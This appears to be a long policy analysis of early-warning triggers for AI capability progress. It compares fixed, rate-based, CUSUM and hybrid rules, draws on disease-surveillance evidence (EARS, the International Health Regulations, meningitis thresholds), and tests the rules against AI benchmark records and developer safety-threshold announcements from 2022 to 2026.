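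Inspectors have a large advantage over anyone monitoring AI. Because mass is conserved, they know the true balance should be zero, so nobody needs to estimate a normal rate of loss, and nobody has an excuse to revise it. AI progress has no natural zero, so the parties would have to negotiate a baseline.

### Leaving a gap before the period under test

If the parties still want a moving baseline to catch changes of pace, they can end it some time before the period they are testing. Suppose the index has been rising by 5 points per test and then gradually speeds up, with steps of 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, reaching 180 at month 8. The table compares each step with the average of three earlier steps, first using the three immediately before it and then skipping the two most recent.

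| Month | Step | Excess without a gap | Excess with a gap of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

A trigger set at an excess of 3 points fires at month 6 with the gap, two months before the index reaches the danger level. Without the gap, it does not fire as long as the acceleration continues at this rate, because the baseline speeds up along with the index. The gap makes no difference in history A, where the older steps were also 5 points.

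Disease surveillance offers evidence on gaps between the baseline and the current day, because one widely used system has versions with and without them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for short events such as the Olympic Games, where health officials have little past data. Its C1 method raises an alarm when the day's cases exceed the average of the previous seven days by three standard deviations. C2 also uses a seven-day average but ends it two days earlier, leaving a gap that *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls a guard band. C3 adds up the excesses from C2 over three days.

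In *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (2005), Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues tested these methods at the CDC against two that need five years of past data. They generated 56,000 six-year sets of daily case counts and added outbreaks of ten types to most of them.

| Method | Baseline | Outbreaks caught | Outbreak-free days with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Last 7 days | 60% | 96–97% |
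| C2 | 7 days, after a 2-day gap | 71% | 96–97% |
| C3 | As C2, with three days added up | 82% | 95% |
| Historical limits | 5 years | 44% | 96–97% |
| Seasonally adjusted CUSUM | 5 years | 82.5% | 89% |

C1 and C2 differ only in the gap, which raised the share of outbreaks caught from 60% to 71% with about the same rate of false alarms. C3 caught as many outbreaks as the five-year CUSUM and gave false alarms on about 17 days a year, compared with 41 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM, C1, C2 and C3 took similar times to detect an outbreak. Hutwagner and colleagues concluded that a long record brought no strong advantage.

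Fricker and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion three years later. They adjusted every method to give one false alarm per 100 days on average, so that none could look better just by being more sensitive. Their CUSUM also worked differently, in that each day they fitted a trend to recent data, predicted that day's cases, and added up the prediction errors. In one set of medium-sized outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught 25% to 35%, while a CUSUM with an eight-week baseline caught nearly 80% of those lasting 15 days. When C1 and C2 detected an outbreak, they were up to a day or two faster. In a setting with few daily cases, C1 missed 85% to 90% of outbreaks. CUSUMs with baselines of 30 or 56 days caught nearly all the larger outbreaks, taking two days on average to detect the shortest of these and four to detect the longest.

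Fricker and colleagues also found that a short baseline can absorb the outbreak it is meant to help detect. Among the largest outbreaks, C1 and a CUSUM with a seven-day baseline missed long ones more often than shorter ones. If they didn't raise an alarm early, the outbreak entered the baseline and began to look normal. The two-day gap in C2 prevented much of this, although C2 did only slightly better than C1 overall.

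The two studies probably disagree because they tested different CUSUMs. Hutwagner and colleagues compared each count with a five-year average for the season. That average may be too low if cases have been rising, which would help explain the many false alarms. Fricker and colleagues' version adjusted to recent trends. Their comparison is fairer because it holds false alarms equal. It also suggests that adding up small excesses helps in itself, because a simple daily threshold with the same eight-week baseline as the CUSUM still missed far more outbreaks. Both studies used simulated data.

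For AI, this evidence supports the gap and the running total more than it supports the baseline that worked best. An eight-week baseline contains 56 daily observations, which would take more than nine years to collect with a test every two months. A more serious problem is that a faster pace of AI progress may not end, whereas the longest outbreaks in Fricker and colleagues' study lasted only about a quarter as long as the baseline. A method that fits the recent trend and looks only for departures from it would treat history A as normal. That suits disease surveillance, because a slow rise in cases as a town grows is not an outbreak, but a government worried about a fixed danger level needs to detect a slow rise towards it.

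### When a frozen baseline goes out of date

The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief acknowledges that a baseline year is useful but adds that it may be "too inflexible to remain robust in the long term". In history A, every model after month 6 exceeds the threshold of 165, so the alarm stays on, as it does with any fixed threshold that progress has passed. A fixed allowance can also go out of date. If 6 points per test becomes the ordinary pace, a CUSUM with an allowance of 3 will signal an emergency indefinitely.

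The parties can fix much of this by requiring a notification only when the index first crosses the threshold, and then setting the next threshold 15 points higher. This amounts to a series of fixed levels. History A would produce a notification every six months, at 165, 180 and 195, and history B would produce one at almost every test. For the CUSUM, the parties can restart the total at zero after each alarm. A steady 6 points per test would then produce a notification every six months, which is tolerable for a pace the parties originally considered worrying.

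If even that is too many, the parties can raise the allowance or choose a new base date, but they should do so by joint decision at a scheduled review, because automatic updates hid the climb in the first place. A government under commercial pressure may still agree to call a faster pace normal, but a review at least requires someone to propose the change and look at the size of the rise before accepting it.

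The objection is more serious for safeguards than for notifications. A developer that must keep expensive protections on a model because it exceeds a 2023 baseline has to keep paying for them, even if a dozen unprotected models can do the same things. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they are using. A notification could go further and give the model's margin over both its best rival and the frozen baseline. In the earlier example of two developers alternating in the lead, the model that passes 180 is 4 points above its best rival and 32 points above the frozen baseline, and the recipient would want to know both.

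## How both triggers would have performed on AI progress from 2022 to 2026

The 8-point trigger would have fired for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and then not again before the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's record of ECI scores, GPT-3.5 beat the previous best model by 8.7 points. The largest gain by a record-setting model after that was 7.2 points, for GPT-4 in March 2023, and no later gain exceeded 5.9 points. Yet the best score rose by 35 points over those years, and Epoch finds that its rate of growth nearly doubled. The record looks more like a slower version of history A than like history B.

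Epoch calculated these scores retrospectively, and the paper behind the index dates from 2025, so no government could have followed the index during 2024. The dates below are the earliest at which a well-equipped monitor could have noticed something.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch dates the 90% speed-up in the best ECI score to April 2024. Suppose evaluators had tested the best model from any developer every two months:

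| Test date | Best model so far | Score | Gain since last test | Gain over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 1 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 1 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 July 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 1 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 November 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
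| 1 January 2025 | o1 | 142.3 | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| 1 March 2025 | o1 | 142.3 | 0 | 15.7 |
| 1 May 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 4.5 | 19.5 |

A trigger set at double the old pace, measured over twelve months, would have detected this acceleration, but the date depends on which model is used as the starting point for the old pace. If it is GPT-3.5, from March 2022, the best score had been rising by about 4 points a year, and the trigger would have fired on 1 November 2024. If it is Google's GLaM, which is only three months older but scored almost 10 points lower, the old pace was nearly 8 points a year, and the trigger would have fired on 1 January 2025. Both dates are between six and nine months after the change.

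A series of fixed levels would have done about as well. The best score passed 120 in March 2023, 130 in May 2024, 140 in December 2024 and 150 in August 2025. The gap between notifications fell from fourteen months to seven, so an official who knew nothing about slopes could have seen by December 2024 that progress had sped up. But none of these levels has a known link to harm, so the official would have learned little beyond the pace of progress.

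The CUSUM from the worked example would have missed the acceleration. It allows a rise of 3 points per test, or 18 a year, and even after April 2024 the best score rose by only about 17 a year. With an allowance of 2 points, the total would have peaked at 7.5 in May 2025, just short of the alarm threshold of 8. A threshold of 7 would have triggered the alarm in January 2025, but it is easy to choose 7 in hindsight.

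Lowering the step trigger to 5 points would have added three notifications, for GPT-4 in May 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro in July 2024 (which would have cleared the trigger by less than a tenth of a point) and o1 in January 2025. The GPT-4 notification would have resembled the false alarm on history C, because the best score rose by only 1.5 points over the following year. The size of GPT-4's jump is also uncertain, since Epoch's interval for its score runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

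Epoch AI's April 2026 study also tested what shape the change had. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. On the ECI, time horizon and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so two years after the break, the data could not distinguish them from the two lines. If the two lines are right, there was no further change in trend to report to a government notified in 2024, whereas if progress is hyperbolic, that government should expect another notification soon.

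The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, was the exception. It allows models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This matters to anyone using the ECI as an early sign of skill in, for example, laboratory work.

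### The same acceleration in time horizons

Epoch finds a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons and dates it to October 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report in March 2025 gave a doubling time of seven months. The report mentioned that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, but this rested on six data points. METR's 2026 update confirmed the faster trend, at about three and a half months. So the first hint came within half a year of Epoch's date for the speed-up, and confirmation took more than a year.

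METR's drop from seven months to three and a half is a slope ratio of 2, compared with Epoch's 1.4. A trigger set at 1.5 would fire on METR's figures but not on Epoch's, although both are based on the same test results. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing different periods.

Part of the speed-up may also come from the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2023 and 2024 mostly had horizons in that range. But this can't explain the fast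 doublings of 2025, because horizons were longer by then and Fithian's curve is close to straight again at those lengths.

Time horizons still seem better suited to a relative trigger than to a fixed one. METR treats the human working time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. With a doubling time of three and a half months, an error of that size would shift the date on which a model passes a fixed horizon by about four months. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

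### Claude Mythos Preview

The slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 mentioned earlier are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026. A trigger set at 1.5 would have fired no matter which earlier model was used as the breakpoint, while a trigger set at 2 would have fired for only some of those choices. The range is wide because a breakpoint near the end of the record leaves few models on the later line, so one unusually good model can make that line much steeper.

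Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, so it could have detected the jump and sent a notification before the release. It was much harder to know whether the new pace would last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, whose title describes a jump near the top of the range, gives two reasons for doubt. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. If the jump came from Anthropic using more computation than its trend implied, later models might fall back towards the old pace. Anthropic may also optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch's, which would inflate its score. If the first explanation is right, Mythos was another case of history C.

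Later models made it less likely that the jump at Mythos was purely a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos. The argument fails once the unreleased models that METR saw are included. This is a problem for an outside monitor, who would have only the public models.

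A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to help with research, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern might be noise.

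### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better evidence than these chart readers, but it could publish little of it. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training data and staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's headline estimate was a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

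METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A government receiving a notification from a rival should expect similar redactions, since the evidence that best supports a claim of acceleration is likely to be what competitors most want.

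The estimate of 1.9 also shows that a doubling is a poor firing level when the speed-up is itself close to a doubling. If the pace changed all at once in October 2025, a twelve-month window set at 1.5 times the old pace would have fired around May 2026, but the same window set at twice the old pace would never have fired. The CUSUM from the worked example would have fired in August 2026. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, or 4.8 points every two months, which is almost the pace of history A.

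Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of research speed, and its public position on the threshold changed several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey it cited was small and asked questions that were too coarse. In its next report, in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident that it was still below the threshold, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

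METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. If METR was right about July, the public learned of a possible crossing almost four months late.

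Much of the delay came from the condition that AI must plausibly account for the speed-up. METR estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it lacked decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, which counts against one explanation for Mythos.

Cotra's arithmetic shows why the cause is hard to infer from staff productivity. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally rises ninefold a year, and 81-fold when the pace doubles. If more chips and better methods normally contribute a factor of 3 each, and chips still contribute 3, methods have to contribute 27, which is three years of ordinary improvement in one. Research depends on experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments stays the same,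 researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of 3, or ninefold. Cotra's range for this speedup is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easier discoveries have been made.

In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff estimated that AI had sped them up by as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them much. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI was as useful as having technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. If that doubt is right and Cotra's arithmetic is roughly correct, AI alone could not yet have doubled Anthropic's progress when Mythos appeared. That fits METR's view that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

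### Whose trend to follow

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's forum thread that was still running after METR's report came out, offers a simpler explanation. The industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and took the lead. Anthropic didn't speed up that year, but did by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company therefore roughly doubled its pace once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic's speed-up might then just reflect the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with little help from AI agents.

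Epoch's scores support the first part of this. The table shows each developer's pace from its best model at the start of each period to its best model at the end.

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2022 to May 2024 | 4.5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |

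Anthropic's pace hardly changed in 2024, while OpenAI's nearly quadrupled. However, OpenAI's ratio depends heavily on the starting model. It falls from 3.9 to 1.7 if we start with InstructGPT, which came out seven weeks before GPT-3.5 and scores 14 points lower. The direction of the change agrees with nostalgebraist, but its size could be almost anything from a modest speed-up to a huge one.

The explanation for Anthropic's later break is harder to check. METR cautioned that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised METR's estimate, which fits a company catching up on a method it had adopted late. METR nevertheless judged that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but its reasons are redacted.

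A total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts speeds up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the growth rate of their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share increased. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Similarly, the best ECI score rises faster when a developer that is improving more quickly takes the lead.

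A trigger applied to each developer separately would have required a warning about OpenAI around the end of 2024 and another about Anthropic in 2026. A trigger applied to the best model from any developer would have fired on the first acceleration, but perhaps not on the second until Anthropic was leading. By January 2026, the best score's twelve-month gain had fallen back to 11.7 points, below the stricter of the two firing levels above, even though Anthropic had already sped up. The best score better indicates how soon a dangerous model will exist, but a developer's own trend can show earlier that the leader is about to change.

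### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest ratio in the record comes from the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which nobody outside the company could see at the time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to these losses and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a ratio of 7.1. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten. A trigger set at double the old pace over a twelve-month window would have fired by April 2026, if OpenAI had trained and measured a new model by then. OpenAI published the figures on 22 November and the analysis followed two days later, so outsiders learned of the break nine months after it happened, mostly because OpenAI had kept the figures secret.

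The change of pace greatly shortens the time a developer would take to reach a fixed limit on loss. Pachocki's window begins at a loss of about 0.70, and a developer at 0.76 would need almost three years to reach it at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that most of the break has a known explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the methods its staff had accumulated, and then quickly trained larger models with computing power it already had. gw argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is certainly true.

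OpenAI's earlier losses are consistent with this. They fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch dates a year apart, and then by only about 0.03 in the two years to GPT-4.5. The pace since February 2026 is about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nine times the pace in the slow period before GPT-4.5. A baseline taken from a stalled period makes any recovery look dramatic. A warning would still have been reasonable, because two years of delayed progress arriving within months leaves other people as little time to prepare as a true acceleration would. But it would be a mistake to assume that the new pace must continue.

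Anthropic's figures are inconclusive. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That would fit a recovery specific to OpenAI plus a smaller speed-up at both companies, though the two measure loss on different texts.

The capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. In the 5 December research note that Techkoll summarises, METR tentatively attributes this to how well models turn extra output, such as longer reasoning, into better answers. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and its contribution to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time. Both the ECI and METR's index let models write at length, so the skill raises scores on both. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

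If the explanation is right, a relative trigger on the ECI would have fired on the reasoning models of 2024 but not on OpenAI's pretraining advance of 2026, and a trigger on loss would have done the opposite. Neither measure can show which change was more dangerous.

### Fixed thresholds that developers have declared crossed

The record of fixed thresholds is easier to date because developers announce when they apply stricter safeguards, but it is less clear when their models crossed the thresholds.

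| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Developer's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule out a crossing |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, a coding model | High, cyberattacks | Treated as High |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyberattacks | Confirmed |

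Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that it needed them. The model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons had improved enough that the company could no longer show, as it had for earlier models, that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards tightened protection of the model's weights and blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests. OpenAI reasoned similarly eight weeks later, when it applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

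These alarms thus went off because of uncertainty, before there was proof, which is what a warning system needs. But both companies announced their decisions on the day they released the models, so outsiders had no advance notice. It is also hard to tell whether the alarms were false, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the threshold was too cautious or that the safeguards worked.

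A relative trigger on the ECI would not have flagged Claude Opus 4, which scored 143.1, only 1.4 points above Anthropic's previous best model and well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, released five weeks earlier, scored 3.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had not declared that it had crossed a threshold. The two companies used different tests and thresholds, so this does not prove that Claude Opus 4 was the more dangerous model. But it shows that a broad index can be nearly flat when a developer's biological tests stop being reassuring.

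The twelve-month rate trigger would have been more useful at that point. It would have fired between November 2024 and January 2025, five to seven months before Anthropic's announcement. A health ministry would have had enough time to begin preparing, but it could not have known from a rising general index to prepare for biological weapons rather than cyberattacks.

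## Combining absolute and relative triggers

A hybrid trigger uses both the level of capability and how much it has changed. It could give early notice, as a rate trigger does, and indicate which danger to prepare for, as a fixed threshold does. How well it works depends on how the rule combines the two measures.

### Four hybrid designs

The "Either" rule requires notification when a test score is 164.2 or higher, or has risen by at least 8 points since the last test. "Both" requires notification only when the same test meets both conditions. "Projected crossing" divides the distance to the danger level by the current rate of increase, and requires notification when the result is five months or less. "Tiered" requires the parties to consult after a rise of 8 points, and to issue an emergency notification when the score reaches 164.2.

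| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Month 6, with six months of lead time | Month 2, with three months | False alarm at month 2 |
| Both | Never: missed warning | Month 4, with one month | No notification |
| Projected crossing | Month 8, with four months | Month 2, with three months | False alarm at month 2, withdrawn at month 4 |
| Tiered | Notification at month 6 | Consultation at month 2, notification at month 4 | Consultation at month 2, notification at month 8 |

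"Either" fires as soon as one of its two triggers does, so it gives good warning of A and B but also raises the false alarms of both triggers. "Both" avoids the false alarm on C, but it misses history A for the same reason the step trigger does, and it gives only one month of warning on B when the recipient needs three. A rule of this kind suits decisions where acting wrongly does more harm than acting late, such as halting a company's research, but a late warning usually does more harm than a false one.

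Projected crossing uses the estimate of time left that an official would make anyway:

(danger level − score) / speed ≤ reaction time + test interval

With a reaction time of three months and a test every two months, the limit is five months, so the rule is equivalent to an alarm level of 180 − 5 × speed. This is the alarm-level formula, but it uses the measured speed instead of an assumed one and leaves out the error allowance.

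| Measured speed, points a month | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 177.5 |
| 2.5 | 167.5 |
| 4 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 |

Because the alarm level falls as progress speeds up, any steady climb from well below 180 produces a notification three to five months before the index reaches the danger level. Projected crossing even fires on the climb of 3 points per test that the CUSUM never detects. It does so at month 16, when the index is at 174, four months before the danger level. The rule also does not fire on large jumps from a low level. After a jump from 90 to 102 in two months, the projected time to the danger level is still 13 months.

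The rule has three weaknesses. It needs an agreed danger level, so it gives up the main diplomatic attraction of a relative trigger. It is as sensitive to noise as the rate trigger, so evaluators should measure the speed over six months instead of two. If the index was rising by 2.5 points a month before month 0, the longer window gives the same dates as the shorter one in all three histories. But it projects 4.9 months for B at month 2, which is so close to the limit that a small error could delay the notification until month 4.

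The last weakness is that the trigger can miss a jump that follows a stall. If the index stops at 176, the projected time to the danger level is infinite and no notification is due, yet the next model could score 188. This is realistic, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for about two years before it began to fall quickly. A fixed threshold close to the danger level would cover this case, because it requires notification however fast the index is rising.

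"Tiered" best handles the problem that B and C look identical at month 2. The developer may know whether the gain came from a one-off change of method or whether a larger model is already in training, and a consultation lets the recipient ask. The recipient can also begin modest preparations without treating the jump as an emergency. Between rivals, though, a consultation discloses the advance just as a notification would, so its advantage over notification is mostly for the recipient.

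The emergency notification at month 8 in history C is harder to defend, because at that pace the index is still thirty months from 180. The parties could avoid it by requiring both a score of 164.2 and a projected time to 180 of five months or less. History A would then trigger the notification at month 8 instead of month 6, and history C would not trigger it until month 34, four months before the danger level. This version would also need a fixed trigger level near 180 in case progress stalls.

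### False alarms from measurement error

The three histories contain no measurement error, which can set off a trigger even if nothing unusual has happened. Suppose that evaluators test the best models of five developers every two months, or 30 tests a year, and that each trigger has a 2% chance of firing by mistake at each test. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

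1 − (1 − chance per test)^30

With one trigger, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 30 tests is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If either of two triggers is enough to send a notification, the chance rises to 70%, because each test has two chances of a false alarm. If both must fire, the chance is about 1%, because the probability that both give a false alarm on the same test is only 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

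The errors in a level and a step on the same index are not independent, because both use the latest score. If that score is 3 points too high, the error adds 3 points to both. If score errors follow a bell curve, have the same spread at every test and are independent from one test to the next, then when one trigger gives a false alarm, the other does too about 31% of the time, instead of the 2% expected if the level and step errors were independent.

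| Chance that the other trigger also fires falsely | "Either": at least one false alarm a year | "Both": at least one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 70% | 1% |
| 31% (level and step on one index) | 64% | 17% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 45% | 45% |

Correlation helps the "either" rule slightly but greatly weakens the "both" rule. The protection from the "both" rule depends on measuring the level and the change with different sources, such as a laboratory-skills test and a broad index.

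Developers can also share errors. If answers to a popular benchmark leak onto the internet, every company's next model may score too high in the same round of tests. In the extreme case where all five developers have the same error each time, one trigger has only an 11% chance of any false alarm in a year. But five governments or companies would send that false alarm at once, and the recipient could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

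The same arithmetic applies to missed warnings. If each trigger has a 90% chance of catching a real danger and the misses are independent, the "either" rule catches 99% of dangers and the "both" rule catches 81%. A government choosing between the two rules would also need to know how often real dangers occur. The "either" rule produces about 1.2 false alarms a year when errors are independent, so if a real danger arises once in five years, only about one notification in seven would be genuine.

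Repeating the test before sending a notification is a better way to reduce false alarms than requiring both triggers. If the repeat has independent errors, the chance that one trigger wrongly fires twice is 0.04%, and the "either" rule with a repeat has a yearly false-alarm rate of about 2%. This rule still warns about histories A and B, but later, by however long the repeat takes. Reusing the same questions would remove random error but not the effect of leaked answers, so the repeat should use new questions, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recently disclosed software flaws.

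A repeat would not rule out history C, in which the jump is real but no danger follows. The percentages above are therefore a lower limit on how often a recipient would see a warning followed by no danger.

### The test for international health emergencies

Governments already use a hybrid trigger for disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations require almost every country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. In the text with the 2024 amendments, Annex 2 has a fixed part and a flexible part.

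The fixed part is a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A country must report a single case of any of them, even if the patient recovers and nobody else falls ill. Other events go through four questions, and a country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
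- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Parts of this test are relative. An impact can count as serious because the number of cases is large "for the given place, time or population", and an event can be unusual for its area or season. Fifty cases of influenza may be routine in January but unusual in July. The questions also cover unlisted diseases, and the 2024 amendments mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

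The regulations also have a version of the tiered design. Under Article 8, a country that lacks the information to complete the test should still keep WHO advised and consult it. WHO's Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the country and a committee of experts, so a country risks less by sending an uncertain notification.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) measured how well the four questions work. An investigator applied them to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who had not seen the investigator's answers then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

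| | Events | Test required notification |
|---|---|---|
| Of international concern | 46 | 44 (96%) |
| Not of international concern | 129 | 80 (62%) |

The test missed almost nothing, but nearly two notifications in three would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues consider this the right balance while countries send few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than checking a harmless one. The volume does seem low. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, by December 2011 WHO had posted only 24 events reported by the United States, half of them about influenza.

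The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement least often on seriousness, at 50% of events, compared with 58% for unusualness, 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. The study may understate how useful the question about unusualness is, because its sample contained only emerging diseases, which are new or increasing almost by definition. An ordinary week of hospital reports would include more events that the question could rule out. Even so, the results suggest that two governments could interpret "a serious or unusual advance in AI" differently if an agreement used that phrase.

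Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed the national offices responsible for notifying WHO, and 133 responded. Nearly all found the Annex 2 test useful, but half wanted incidence thresholds for particular diseases to help them answer its questions. The survey also suggests that delay comes less from the test than from clearance requirements and worries about the effects of early notification. About 40% of the offices needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before notifying. Nearly a third worried that telling a neighbouring country early would cause unnecessary alarm there, and 18% worried that contacting WHO early would lead to restrictions on trade or travel.

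*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that only 5% of respondents reported ever having decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share could be higher, since officials may be reluctant to admit failing to do something their job may require.

### Case rates and doublings in meningitis control

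Meningitis epidemics occur every few years in a belt of Africa from Senegal to Ethiopia, mostly in the dry season. WHO's meningitis thresholds for the region combine the "either" and "tiered" designs.

| | Population over 30,000 | Population under 30,000 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 suspected cases per 100,000 in a week | 2 cases in a week, or more cases than in a non-epidemic year | Closer surveillance |
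| Epidemic | 10 suspected cases per 100,000 in a week | 5 cases in a week, or a doubling over three weeks | Vaccination and a special treatment protocol |

Small districts need a different rule because case rates mean little there. In a district of 20,000 people, one case is 5 per 100,000, so two unrelated cases in the same week would count as an epidemic under the main rule. A threshold of five cases is less sensitive to chance, and the doubling rule can catch an outbreak before it reaches five. Like other relative triggers, the doubling rule is unreliable at low levels, since a rise from one case to two to four in successive weeks might be chance.

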